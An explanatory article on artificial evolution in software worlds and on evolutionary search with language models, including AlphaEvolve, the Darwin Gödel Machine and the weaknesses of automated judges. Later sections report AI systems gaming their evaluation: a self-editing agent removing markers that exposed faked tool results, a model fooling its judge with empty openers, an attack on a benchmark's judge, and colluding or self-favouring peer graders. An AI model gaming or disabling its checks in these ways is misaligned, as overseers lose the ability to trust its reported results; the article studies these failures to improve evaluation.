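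Equal time slices favour short programs, which have less to copy. In one set of runs, self-copying programs shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 overnight, over more than 1,500 generations. If copying time is proportional to length, a 22-instruction program makes about 3.6 copies in the time the 80-instruction ancestor needs for one. Some of the shortening was probably easy, because 48 of the ancestor's instructions only marked places in the code. But removing all of those would still leave 32 instructions, so evolution must also have shortened the working part to reach 22.

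Parasites also appeared. These programs had lost their copying instructions and ran a neighbour's instead. Tierra allows this because a program finds its copying procedure by searching memory for a matching pattern, and the nearest match may lie inside another program. A parasite takes little computation to copy but cannot reproduce without hosts, so its fitness depends on how common they are. Hosts that resisted parasites then spread, and in one run they confined the parasites to one end of memory.

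Ray saw such inventions as a reason not to use a fitness function, an explicit rule that scores variants. He argued that freely evolving programs would develop ways to exploit one another that no experimenter would think of, and that artificial selection could never be as creative.

### Avida

When memory and processor time are scarce, selection favors programs that use little of either to copy themselves. If a program also does arithmetic, it has more instructions to copy and run, so selection tends to remove the arithmetic. Avida, a later world of the same kind, counters this by giving extra processor time to programs that perform any of the logic functions its experimenters have listed. A program can use this time to make more copies of itself.

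Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution could produce a function that needs many instructions to work together. The hardest function on their list, "equals", compares two strings of bits and reports where they match. Populations often evolved complex functions by building on simpler ones that had evolved earlier. This depended on selection favouring the simpler functions too, though no particular simpler function was essential. The first programs to perform a complex function differed by only one or two mutations from parents that could not perform it.

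A hypothetical case shows why rewards for intermediate steps matter. Suppose a function needs three mutations, each of which occurs in one copy in a thousand. If only the finished function is rewarded, either all three mutations must occur at once, which happens in one copy in a billion, or a program's descendants must carry the first two without reward until the third occurs, and these may slow down copying. If every step is rewarded, the first mutation spreads until thousands of programs have it, and the second will probably occur within the next few thousand copies.

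So Avida has two sources of selection. Processor time is scarce, and a list written by the experimenters determines who gets more of it.

### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida start with a program that can already copy itself, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts with random bytes. Its "soup" contains 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in an extended version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In every round, the simulator joins programs into random pairs, runs each pair as one program, and splits it again. The code can rewrite either half while it runs. The simulator does not score programs. It keeps their number fixed, so space is scarce from the first round and a program can multiply only by overwriting its partner.

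In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over a soup of interacting programs within 16,000 rounds in about 40 percent of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were about as common with random mutation switched off. Lucky starting programs could not explain the result, since a takeover occurred in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

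A single hand-written replicator planted in a random soup took over within 128 rounds in only 22 percent of runs, although nothing else in the soup could compete with it. While only one copy exists, a bad pairing can destroy it, for example when the replicator lands in the second half of a pair and the code in the first half overwrites it. Drift can therefore eliminate even a variant with an enormous advantage while it is still rare.

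Later work by an overlapping team casts doubt on the explanation of where replicators come from. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that detects a replicator before it has spread. The soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first one appeared, compared with 29 million when bytes were drawn purely at random. But random drawing took only 450,000 programs when the researchers made half of the bytes instructions, and 94,000 after a further small adjustment. Interaction between programs is therefore not especially good at finding replicators, although the quickest random methods relied on the researchers' knowledge of which bytes are useful.

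Replicators can spread only if programs interact. A program that never meets another has nowhere to put a copy, so a random search can keep producing replicators without any of them taking over. Similarly, when Knierim and colleagues prevented programs from assembling longer copied passages out of shorter ones, replicators still appeared but no longer took over the soup. In this world, programs must compete for space for a variant to be selected, but not for it to be produced.

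### A world with 60,000 agents

The programs in these soups do little besides copy themselves, whereas the agents in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) have to find food. The largest worlds in the study have over a million grid cells and more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. Every action uses energy and water. To reproduce, an agent must collect enough "biomass" to build a child, and because the total biomass is fixed, a growing population leaves less for further births. The child inherits its parent's network with small random changes. Agents suffer more damage as they age, and when they die, whatever they carried stays where they fell. They don't learn during their lives, and they receive no rewards.

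One of the worlds is a beach, with sea on one side and dry land on the other. At first, the agents on land die of thirst and those in the water multiply. Some of these wander ashore, fail to find their way back, and die there. Their biomass is building material that the agents in the sea can't reach. In a typical run without a compass, the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled by step 50,000, and the population starved, with the last agent dying around step 185,000.

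The same biomass is a large reward for any agent that can walk inland, eat and return to the water. With a compass, populations often evolved this behaviour, which the researchers call mining. They counted it as present when uneaten biomass on land fell at least 10 percent from its peak. There were four runs for each combination of world size and compass:

| World (cells) | Starting agents | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
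|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

There were only four runs per setting, but a further 192 runs at two of the sizes showed the same pattern. Populations in worlds of 128 by 128 cells went extinct at about 25 times the rate of those in worlds of 512 by 512, and mining appeared at about six times the rate in the larger worlds. Bejjani and colleagues' explanation is that a larger population is less likely to fall to zero, and that it produces more mutations and so tries out more behaviours. Although mining appeared more reliably in large worlds, the first episode cleared only about 14 percent of the biomass on land in the largest worlds, compared with 82 percent in the smallest, perhaps because a small beach has less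 interior.

The researchers also let agents attack one another in an all-water world. In its largest version, the population was about 63,000 when agents could see the 7-by-7 patch around them and 23,000 when they were blind. Sighted agents attacked less often, in 1.5 percent of actions rather than 6.5, but killed about three times as many agents per attack. This is only weak evidence that they evolved to hunt, because blind agents killed slightly more per attack than sighted ones in worlds of 128 by 128 cells. Blind agents sometimes crowd into clusters, where even a random attack is likely to hit another agent, so a high kill rate doesn't necessarily reflect skill.

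### Language-model agents that can starve

The networks that evolved on the beach began with random weights, whereas a language model already has behavioural tendencies before it enters a world with scarce food. This makes it harder to tell whether selection caused a language model's behaviour.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a 9-by-9 grid where they could gather food, move, trade, attack, rest or train. Each agent lost a fixed amount of food every turn, called the upkeep, and died if it ran out. Two runs with an upkeep of 2 had 76 and 85 attacks. The number fell to 63 at an upkeep of 4, 61 at 5, 39 at 6 and 19 at 7.

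At an upkeep of 7, the game lasted 20 turns rather than 60, and the agents took only 201 actions in total. Attacks made up 9 percent of these, compared with roughly 12 or 13 percent at an upkeep of 2. Most of the decline came from agents dying before they could fight, so it doesn't show that hunger made them peaceful. Trade rose and then fell, with 11 or 12 exchanges at the lowest upkeep, 29 at an upkeep of 5 and 8 at an upkeep of 7. There was only one run at each level above 2.

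In a separate experiment, upkeep stayed at 2 and agents could reproduce. Eight "providers" could propose to eight "choosers", who accepted or refused. Over 40 turns, the agents made no attacks, tried to reproduce 17 times, had three offspring and sent eight messages. Pasichnyk concludes that competition for mates eliminates aggression, but the evidence is a single run on a smaller grid, and the agents could take actions that were unavailable in the survival games. Seven of the 19 agents died, although the paper describes this as pressure under which all agents survive. The choice of model could also matter, as Pasichnyk cites another study in which GPT-4o and Gemini had attack rates above 80 percent when resources were scarce.

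None of the survival games involved selection in the full sense, because no agent could reproduce and every game started from scratch. The attack counts therefore measure how one fixed model responds to hunger, and we can't infer from them whether a population would evolve to attack more or less.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from the company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, adds reproduction and inheritance. Twenty agents, all running the same DeepSeek model, start on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy each and at most 100 timesteps to live. They can give energy to one another or steal it. An agent with enough energy can create a child, which inherits its parent's personality trait scores with random changes. Agents can also leave behind texts, called artifacts, that others can read and edit. A run ends when all the agents are dead or after 3,000 timesteps. The study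 includes five runs for each set of conditions.

In the standard version, with scarce food, populations lasted 1,671 timesteps on average. When the instructions encouraged creativity, populations lasted only 108 timesteps, barely longer than one lifespan, because the agents wrote many artifacts and neglected to forage or reproduce. Children always received the same instructions as their parents, so selection could not remove the encouragement. If some parents had passed on a prompt with no mention of creativity, their descendants might have replaced the others.

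Populations with abundant food lasted 419 timesteps on average and showed more aggression than those in the standard version. These agents also saw the previous 20 timesteps instead of one, so a fairer comparison is with agents that had the longer memory but scarce food. Their populations lasted 755 timesteps. Abundance therefore still seems to have shortened survival, although with only five runs per condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. These averages describe whole populations, so they don't show which personality traits left more copies within a population.

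In the summer of 2026 Cognizant opened a TerraLingua world to the public. Its *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes an agent that robbed a newborn of 20 units of energy and left a note boasting about it. One lineage wrote nearly 6,000 poems over about 28 generations, and another lineage imposed breeding quotas on its members until some rebelled. A satirical scripture about search rankings grew to more than 2,550 numbered practices before a rival faction destroyed almost all of them.

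These are all anecdotes, which Cognizant chose from a single world with no control group. Cognizant's staff had also planted the scripture themselves. The poetry anecdote doesn't show whether poets left more children than other agents, because descendants who learned a family habit would write poems even if the habit had no effect on their reproduction or slightly reduced it.

### What the designers chose

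It is partly right to say that the beach has no selector, since nobody compared the agents or decided that mining was good, and mining isn't in the rules. Tierra is a less clear case because its reaper counts errors as well as age, which makes it a crude evaluator. Avida rewards named tasks, so it has a written test for part of what it selects.

Even when nothing scores the agents, a designer decides what is scarce and how it is divided, and different decisions would favour different variants. In Tierra, if each program received processor time in proportion to its length, programs of 22 and 80 instructions would finish copying themselves about equally often, and shorter programs would lose most of their advantage. In the beach simulation, the researchers decided whether agents had a compass. In worlds of 512 by 512 cells, all four populations with a compass survived and all four without one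 died out.

The choice of programming language can matter even more. Besides Brainfuck, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. They also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. No replicators arose in billions of executions, or in a variant of the language where 25 bytes were enough. Yet when the researchers added a replicator to either of these soups, its copies often took over quickly. Programs competed for space in every language, but in SUBLEQ there were no replicators among them until the researchers added one. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) also points out that the Brainfuck soup depends on a fixed interpreter, the software that gives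 the bytes their meaning.

Some designers acknowledge that their simulator's rules impose selection. Pichler and Cañamero (2007), in *An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour*, built a world without a global fitness function, where agents compete for energy and evolve their own bodies and neural networks. The agents can't copy themselves, so the simulator makes an imperfect copy of an agent once it has moved enough surplus energy into a separate store. Pichler and Cañamero describe this rule as a fitness criterion, which they tried to keep as free of unintended bias as they could. Their simulator also adds random agents whenever the population falls below a minimum. *TerraLingua* acknowledges that its simulator hard-codes how personality traits vary and how selection acts on them, but it attributes the evolution of artifacts to the agents' own interactions.

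So the designers of these worlds caused the selection without choosing most of its results. Someone who runs a company's agents could be in the same position. Suppose an operator gives the agents a fixed amount of memory, lets busy ones start copies of themselves, and deletes agents at random when the memory is full. This favours whichever agents start the most copies. The operator may never have thought about that trait and might not want it. For commercial agents the scarce resource is often money, as when a business can't pay its computing bills and goes bankrupt. In what some researchers call the ecosystem scenario, an open environment would select agents in place of human criteria.

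### Why many worlds stop producing anything new

Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing new and increasingly complex things without settling down. Scarcity alone rarely seems to make a system open-ended. In one beach run that Bejjani and colleagues describe, agents with a compass had cleared the land by step 200,000, and the population then stayed much the same for the remaining 1.8 million steps. In the largest worlds, biomass sometimes built up on the beach again and agents resumed mining, but this repeated an earlier solution to a problem they had already faced.

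The simplest way to make copies often wins. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recall earlier work by Walter Fontana, in which the members of the population were functions that took one another as input. The population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, and in some experiments the rules had to exclude it. Tierra's programs could save time by getting shorter, but no program can shrink below the length it needs to copy itself, so once programs are close to that length they can gain little more this way. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw something similar in a Forth world with one long shared memory, where replicators kept changing but stayed broadly alike, and the very short ones were especially stable.

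Unreliable copying can also end a run. In Tierra, programs shortened fastest when mutations affected about one in four of them per generation. Lower rates slowed the shortening, and at higher rates the whole community sometimes died. In Coreworld, another early world of competing programs, researchers planted a fairly complex replicator, which eventually went extinct because its copying introduced too many errors. Even with reliable copying, a population can die out before it discovers anything. This was common on the beach, where 135 of the 192 additional runs ended in extinction.

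*TerraLingua* attributes limited accumulation to the worlds themselves, which it says offer too little to build on. Agents can discover only a limited number of things on a grid with food, but text gives them many more because they can write rules, maps or manifestos that later agents can build on. In the standard version, the longest chain of artifacts, each building on an earlier one, averaged 175 steps. With abundant food and longer memory, it averaged 102, even though those agents produced a larger share of highly novel artifacts. The study argues that novelty must accumulate to count as open-ended, because random noise is also novel.

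This is evidence that texts can build on one another for many steps, but it doesn't establish that the process would continue indefinitely. No run lasted more than 3,000 timesteps, and the average standard population did not last that long. The measurements also depend on Claude models' judgements of which artifacts were novel and which had descended from which. The models rated most artifacts as having no novelty. The study also raises a deeper problem with any such measure. Researchers usually have to say in advance what kinds of novelty they will count, but an open-ended system should produce kinds that nobody anticipated.

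One possible remedy is to keep making the environment harder. Pichler and Cañamero expected competition to do this by itself, since a growing population leaves less free energy and so favours more efficient ways of getting it. Another approach, POET, evolves the environments along with the agents and gradually makes the tasks harder. But POET still optimizes for completing the tasks, so it favours agents that meet a standard someone specified.

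## Fitness functions and automated judges

Most people who evolve programs have a particular goal, so they write a fitness function that defines success. In each generation, an evolutionary algorithm uses the function's scores to decide which variants to copy.

Selection can't act directly on anything the score leaves out. *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two robot arms that reach the same number of targets, although the heavier one drains its energy reserve faster. If the score counts only targets, both arms score the same. If the score were survival time on a fixed energy budget, the lighter arm would leave more copies.

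### One generation

Suppose ten agents take a test and score 40, 45, 50 and so on up to 85. An evolutionary algorithm produces the next generation in four steps:

1. Score every agent on the test.
2. Select the parents, using the scores.
3. Vary the copies of those parents, for example by editing them at random or combining parts of two parents.
4. Replace some or all of the old agents with the new ones.

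Many algorithms also carry the best agent over unchanged, so that a bad edit can't lose it.

Algorithms can select parents in several ways. Truncation selection keeps the top few agents, discards the rest and copies each survivor the same number of times. Tournament selection draws a few agents at random, copies the best of them, and repeats until it has enough parents. If an algorithm runs ten tournaments of two among the ten agents, and can draw the same agent twice, the best agent leaves 1.9 copies on average and the worst leaves 0.1. With tournaments of five, the best leaves 4.1 copies on average and the worst almost never leaves any. Tournaments use only the order of the scores, so an agent that leads by 50 points gains no more than one that leads by 5.

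### How far a test moves a population

Plant and animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the average score of the parents minus the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Heritability, written h², is the fraction of S that the offspring keep on average.

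The ten agents average 62.5. If heritability is 0.4, the equation gives these results:

| Selection rule | Average score of parents | Selection differential | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournaments of two | 70.8 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Keep the best five | 75.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Tournaments of five | 79.0 | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| Keep the best two | 82.5 | 20.0 | 8.0 |

Keeping the best two raises the average most in the first generation. But every agent in the next generation descends from one of those two, so later selection has few differences to act on unless new edits supply them. The equation predicts only one generation at a time because heritability and the spread of scores change as selection proceeds.

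Software copies are often exact, but the heritability of a test score can still be well below 1 because the score depends partly on luck, which copies don't inherit. Suppose the agents' true success rates average 40 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the test uses randomly drawn tasks. Real differences between agents then account for only about 30 percent of the variance in scores with 10 tasks, 72 percent with 60, and 90 percent with 200.

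If an operator copies the top tenth after the 10-task test, the parents' scores are about 32 points above average, but their exact copies average only about 10 points above it on a new test. With 200 tasks, the parents lead by about 19 points and the copies by 17. A short test makes the winners look much better than they are and selects less effectively.

### When the best score is a poor guide

An accurate score can still leave a population stuck on a poor solution, and researchers call such a score deceptive. Suppose a robot in a maze is scored by how close it finishes to the exit. A robot that walks into a blind alley beside the exit scores well, while one that takes the first part of the correct route may score badly because that route initially leads away from the exit.

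Xie and colleagues note that novelty search avoids this problem by ignoring the goal. It compares each variant's behaviour with that of the current population and an archive of earlier variants, and favours those that differ most. In the maze, the behaviour could be the robot's final position, and its novelty could be the average distance from there to the nearest recorded positions. Once several robots have finished in the blind alley, finishing there no longer earns a reward. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley reported that novelty search solved a hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness to the exit solved it in 3.

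Novelty search selects for difference on whatever measure of behaviour the experimenter has chosen. That helped in the maze because walls limited the number of new places robots could go, and one of those places was the exit. On an endless plain, robots could keep finding new places to stop without ever approaching the exit.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps the goal but makes agents compete only with others that have similar features. The experimenter picks a few features, such as an agent's running cost and the length of its answers, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell is a niche that holds the best agent found so far with those features. The algorithm picks an agent from the grid, edits a copy, and measures the copy's features and score. It puts the copy in the matching cell if the cell is empty or the copy scores higher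 than the agent already there.

MAP-Elites selects for the highest score within each niche. If a cheap coding agent solves 55 percent of its tasks and an expensive one solves 80 percent, truncation selection might discard the cheap agent, but MAP-Elites with niches defined by cost keeps it until another cheap agent beats it. Its descendants may later prove useful, perhaps after an edit that makes them cheaper and better. MAP-Elites also keeps any agent that reaches an empty niche, however poor its score, so if niches are defined by answer length, an agent can survive by writing answers of an unusual length.

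### Language models as the source of variation

Most random edits break a program, so older evolutionary algorithms had to try many. A language model can propose edits that are much more likely to produce a program that runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to Evolution through Large Models, a method that used language models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators".

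*Promptbreeder* (2023), by Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to prompts. Each member of its population contained prompts for solving a task and another prompt that told the language model how to rewrite them. The algorithm scored two members on a batch of training questions and replaced the loser with an edited copy of the winner. The rewriting instructions could evolve too. One evolved prompt for school mathematics problems was essentially the single word "SOLUTION", which reached 83.9 percent accuracy. A person might not have thought to try this, but the score did not depend on whether a prompt looked sensible.

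FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, evolved programs for mathematical problems. One problem was to find large cap sets, which are collections of grid points with no three on a line. The language model rewrote a small function that decided the order in which to add points. An evaluator ran the function, checked the resulting set and counted its points. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. It kept several separate populations, called islands, and periodically replaced the worst half of them with descendants of the best programs from the others. This let different approaches develop for a while before they had to compete.

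*ImprovEvolve* (2026) notes that FunSearch evolves a single Python function, while its successor AlphaEvolve can change arbitrary blocks of code. A person supplies the instructions, a first program and an evaluator. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, Gemini models propose changes, and evaluators run and score the new programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct, top-ranked programs return to the database, which uses islands or MAP-Elites to preserve variety. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), the weights of the Gemini models stay fixed throughout, so only the programs evolve.

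Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that, on more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in roughly 75 percent and improved on it in 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 sizes of matrix, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14, leaving two where it fell short. Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. A new scheduling rule recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources on average, and faster code cut training time by 1 percent for Gemini, the family of models that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits.

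By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses of the AlphaEvolve system in areas from DNA sequencing to electricity grids. In the grid project, the system raised the share of problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14 percent to over 88 percent. These are the company's own figures, and it chose which projects to describe.

A more open example is the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes roughly n to the power ω operations, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the upper bound on ω. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first reformulated the problem and designed a better optimizer, which supplied about 60 percent of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then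 refined the optimizer, which supplied the rest.

It is unclear how much of this success depends on evolution in a large population. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that beat ten records for packing circles at a total cost of $28. The script keeps one champion program, calls a language model once per round to change it, and checks the result with an independent verifier. It has no islands or database of programs. At least for circle packing, a good source of edits and a reliable check may matter more than an elaborate way of choosing parents.

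Language models may also bias mutation themselves. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes a recurring observation that they seem to push programs towards particular structures. One way to check this is to have a model rewrite programs for many rounds without scoring them, and see whether the same designs still become common.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve's editors stay the same while the programs they edit evolve. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents edit themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

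The machine starts with one agent, a language model with some code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The model's weights never change, so agents differ only in their tools, prompts and procedures. The modified agent joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Agents stay in the archive permanently. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but even a weak agent keeps some chance. This mattered in a run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, because the lineage of the eventual best agent got worse twice, at iterations 4 and 56. An algorithm that only edited its current best agent would have abandoned that lineage.

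After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The evolved agents could edit individual passages instead of whole files, and could try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. The agents improved less when the original agent made all the edits or when there was no archive.

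The improvements also carried over to other models and tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during evolution, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. An agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, with the evolved agent solving only 24.5 percent of tasks. The agents therefore evolved some general skill, though some of the improvement was probably specific to one test.

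Zhang and colleagues tested agents in stages to reduce the effect of luck on scores. Each SWE-bench agent first attempted 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40 percent and ranked among the top two then attempted another 140. By the earlier calculation, this would raise heritability from 0.3 to 0.9 for the agents that reached the last stage, without testing every agent on 200 tasks. A full run still took about two weeks.

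The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a fixed, human-written procedure for choosing what agents should improve, and on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the test also gets better at improving itself. That assumption is plausible when both tasks are programming, but an agent that learns to write better poetry doesn't thereby learn to edit its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the code that makes the improvements in the same editable program as the code that performs the task.

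They tried this on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on designing rewards for simulated four-legged robots. Over five runs, the median accuracy on papers rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a reviewer that people had designed. Part of this gain was trivial, because the first agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. In robotics, agents wrote the rewards from which a robot learned to walk, and in the final test they had to write a reward that would make a robot raise its body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly scored 0.348, while the median for evolved agents was 0.372. The evolved agents' robots almost always learned to jump, whereas a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task often produced robots that only stood tall. The difference between those two systems was not statistically significant.

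Some of the evolved changes made hyperagents better at making further improvements. When Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from tasks involving papers and robots to grading mathematics, the hyperagents produced better graders than the original agent could. Their edited code included features such as persistent memory and a record of past performance. On programming tasks, hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

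Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses agents by "clade-level metaproductivity", according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. The idea resembles Harris's lineage exponent, since an agent with a mediocre score may still be the best parent if its descendants do well.

Hyperagents could rewrite how they made changes, but in the main experiments they couldn't edit the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

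### What evaluators can check

The safest evaluators directly check what the experimenter wants. For example, any solution that satisfies the constraints of a certain optimization problem proves an upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, regardless of how a program found the solution or whether anyone understands the program. A high score on such a test is a real success unless the checker has a bug.

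Most tests of running code are weaker, because they check only a few cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects stories of programs that passed a test in unwanted ways. In one, researchers were evolving a repair for a faulty sorting program, and the test checked whether its output was in order. The evolved version returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another, the test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and the evolved program deleted the file. In a third, simulated creatures were scored on how far they moved, and they evolved tall bodies that covered distance by falling over.

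Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any that had sped up. Copying in the main population still became faster, because programs had evolved to respond to the test environment's inputs by not copying themselves there, which let them pass the test. Ofria then changed the test to use inputs like those in the main environment, but some programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so they could pass the test by chance.

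These programs exploited their tests without needing a concept of cheating. An empty list satisfied the test, so the variants that returned one left more copies. Such variants are often easier to reach than real solutions, because deleting a file takes fewer edits than repairing a program.

In a more recent example, the language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote out the results of software tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented this. Their code inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and a checker treated any markers in the model's ordinary text as evidence of faked tool use. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real progress. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, one of which removed the markers, so the checker could no longer detect results the model invented.

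The experimenters had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from them. The agents gamed the check even more often when they could see the code. A run that kept only the highest scorer would have kept the agent that disabled the check and discarded the one that partly solved the problem.

An evaluator can also become less reliable as scores rise. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared programs from different stages of runs in three open-source systems for evolving code. Programs from the final stage scored nearly perfectly, at about 1.0, on the proxy, the substitute measure that guided selection. On real data, they scored only 0.58 to 0.60 or found no candidates. Programs from the middle of the runs did not show this drop. Early selection had favoured programs that did the task better, but once most programs did well, the remaining differences in score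 came largely from features that helped only on the proxy.

This suggests testing programs from several stages of the run on fresh data before choosing one, and perhaps stopping the run early. It also helps if someone inspects the programs as they evolve. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes current systems as mostly automated pipelines with limited support for experts who want to steer them. A shortcut can spread for many generations in such a pipeline before anyone reads the code.

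### Language models as judges

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply or a good summary, have no answer that a program can check, so experimenters often ask a language model to grade the results. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found that model judges could favour an answer because of its position or length.

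A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be unsafe to select on, because selection favors the answers it overrates, which may be very rare at first. Suppose a judge is right about 99 percent of variants but gives full marks to the other 1 percent, which are useless. An operator who picks a variant at random will seldom get one of these, but an operator who tests a thousand variants and copies the ten with the highest scores could end up with ten useless ones.

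In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares pairs of answers, it had a win rate of 86.5 percent after the benchmark's correction for length. The researchers had designed the answer to confuse the judge, so the result is evidence of how large a judge's errors can be under deliberate attack.

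Training can produce such tricks without anyone designing them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded when another model judged its answers correct. It learned to write short openings such as "Thought process:" with no solution after them, and the judge often marked these as correct. The paper reports similar errors in several well-known models, and training a judge on examples of such empty answers reduced them. Newer judges may resist these tricks, but an operator who runs selection against a judge for many generations is in effect searching for new ones.

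Evolved judges have a related weakness. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues found that agents imitating human judgements in paper reviewing and mathematics grading were more likely to overfit, meaning that they matched the training examples better than new ones. The researchers therefore used a separate set of examples to choose parents and a third set for the final test. This guards against memorizing particular cases. But if the human decisions are biased, all three sets contain the bias, and an agent that learns it will score well on each.

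### Agents that grade one another

An operator can also get many graders cheaply by having the agents in a population grade each other, but the graders are then competing with the agents they grade.

Suppose ten agents each grade the other nine out of 100, and an agent's score is the average of the grades it receives. Honest agents do work worth 70 and grade everyone accurately. The others form a ring. Their work is worth 60, and they grade outsiders accurately but give one another 100. In a ring of three, each member receives seven grades of 60 and two of 100, an average of 68.9, so the honest agents, who average 70, still score higher. In a ring of four, each member averages 73.3 and outscores the honest agents.

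Here collusion helps only when enough agents already take part, so a single colluding mutant would gain nothing. The operator can raise the number of colluders needed by scoring agents on their median grade instead of their average. Members of a ring of four then score 60, and a ring needs six members to win. A median would not help against a ring that already makes up most of the population.

Agents might favour one another without any agreement between them. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models could often recognize their own summaries and tended to rate them higher than summaries of similar quality from other sources. Models trained to recognize their own text better also preferred it more strongly. If six of ten agents run on the same model, they may inflate one another's scores simply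 because they prefer the same style. The operator could reduce the effect by having agents grade only those built on other models, although models trained on similar data may still have similar preferences.

Peer grading can also reward agents for grading their rivals harshly. An agent that gives everyone else 0 lowers their averages without lowering its own, so in a small population it gains an advantage even if it has no allies. Operators can counter this by assessing the graders, for example by checking some of their grades against answers that people have already verified. This restores an outside standard for at least part of the work.

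### A test that rejected correct answers

A faulty test can distort selection even when no agent tries to exploit it. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used to score the Darwin Gödel Machine, gives an agent a description of a software problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. Hidden tests then determine whether the agent's fix counts as correct. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept 500.

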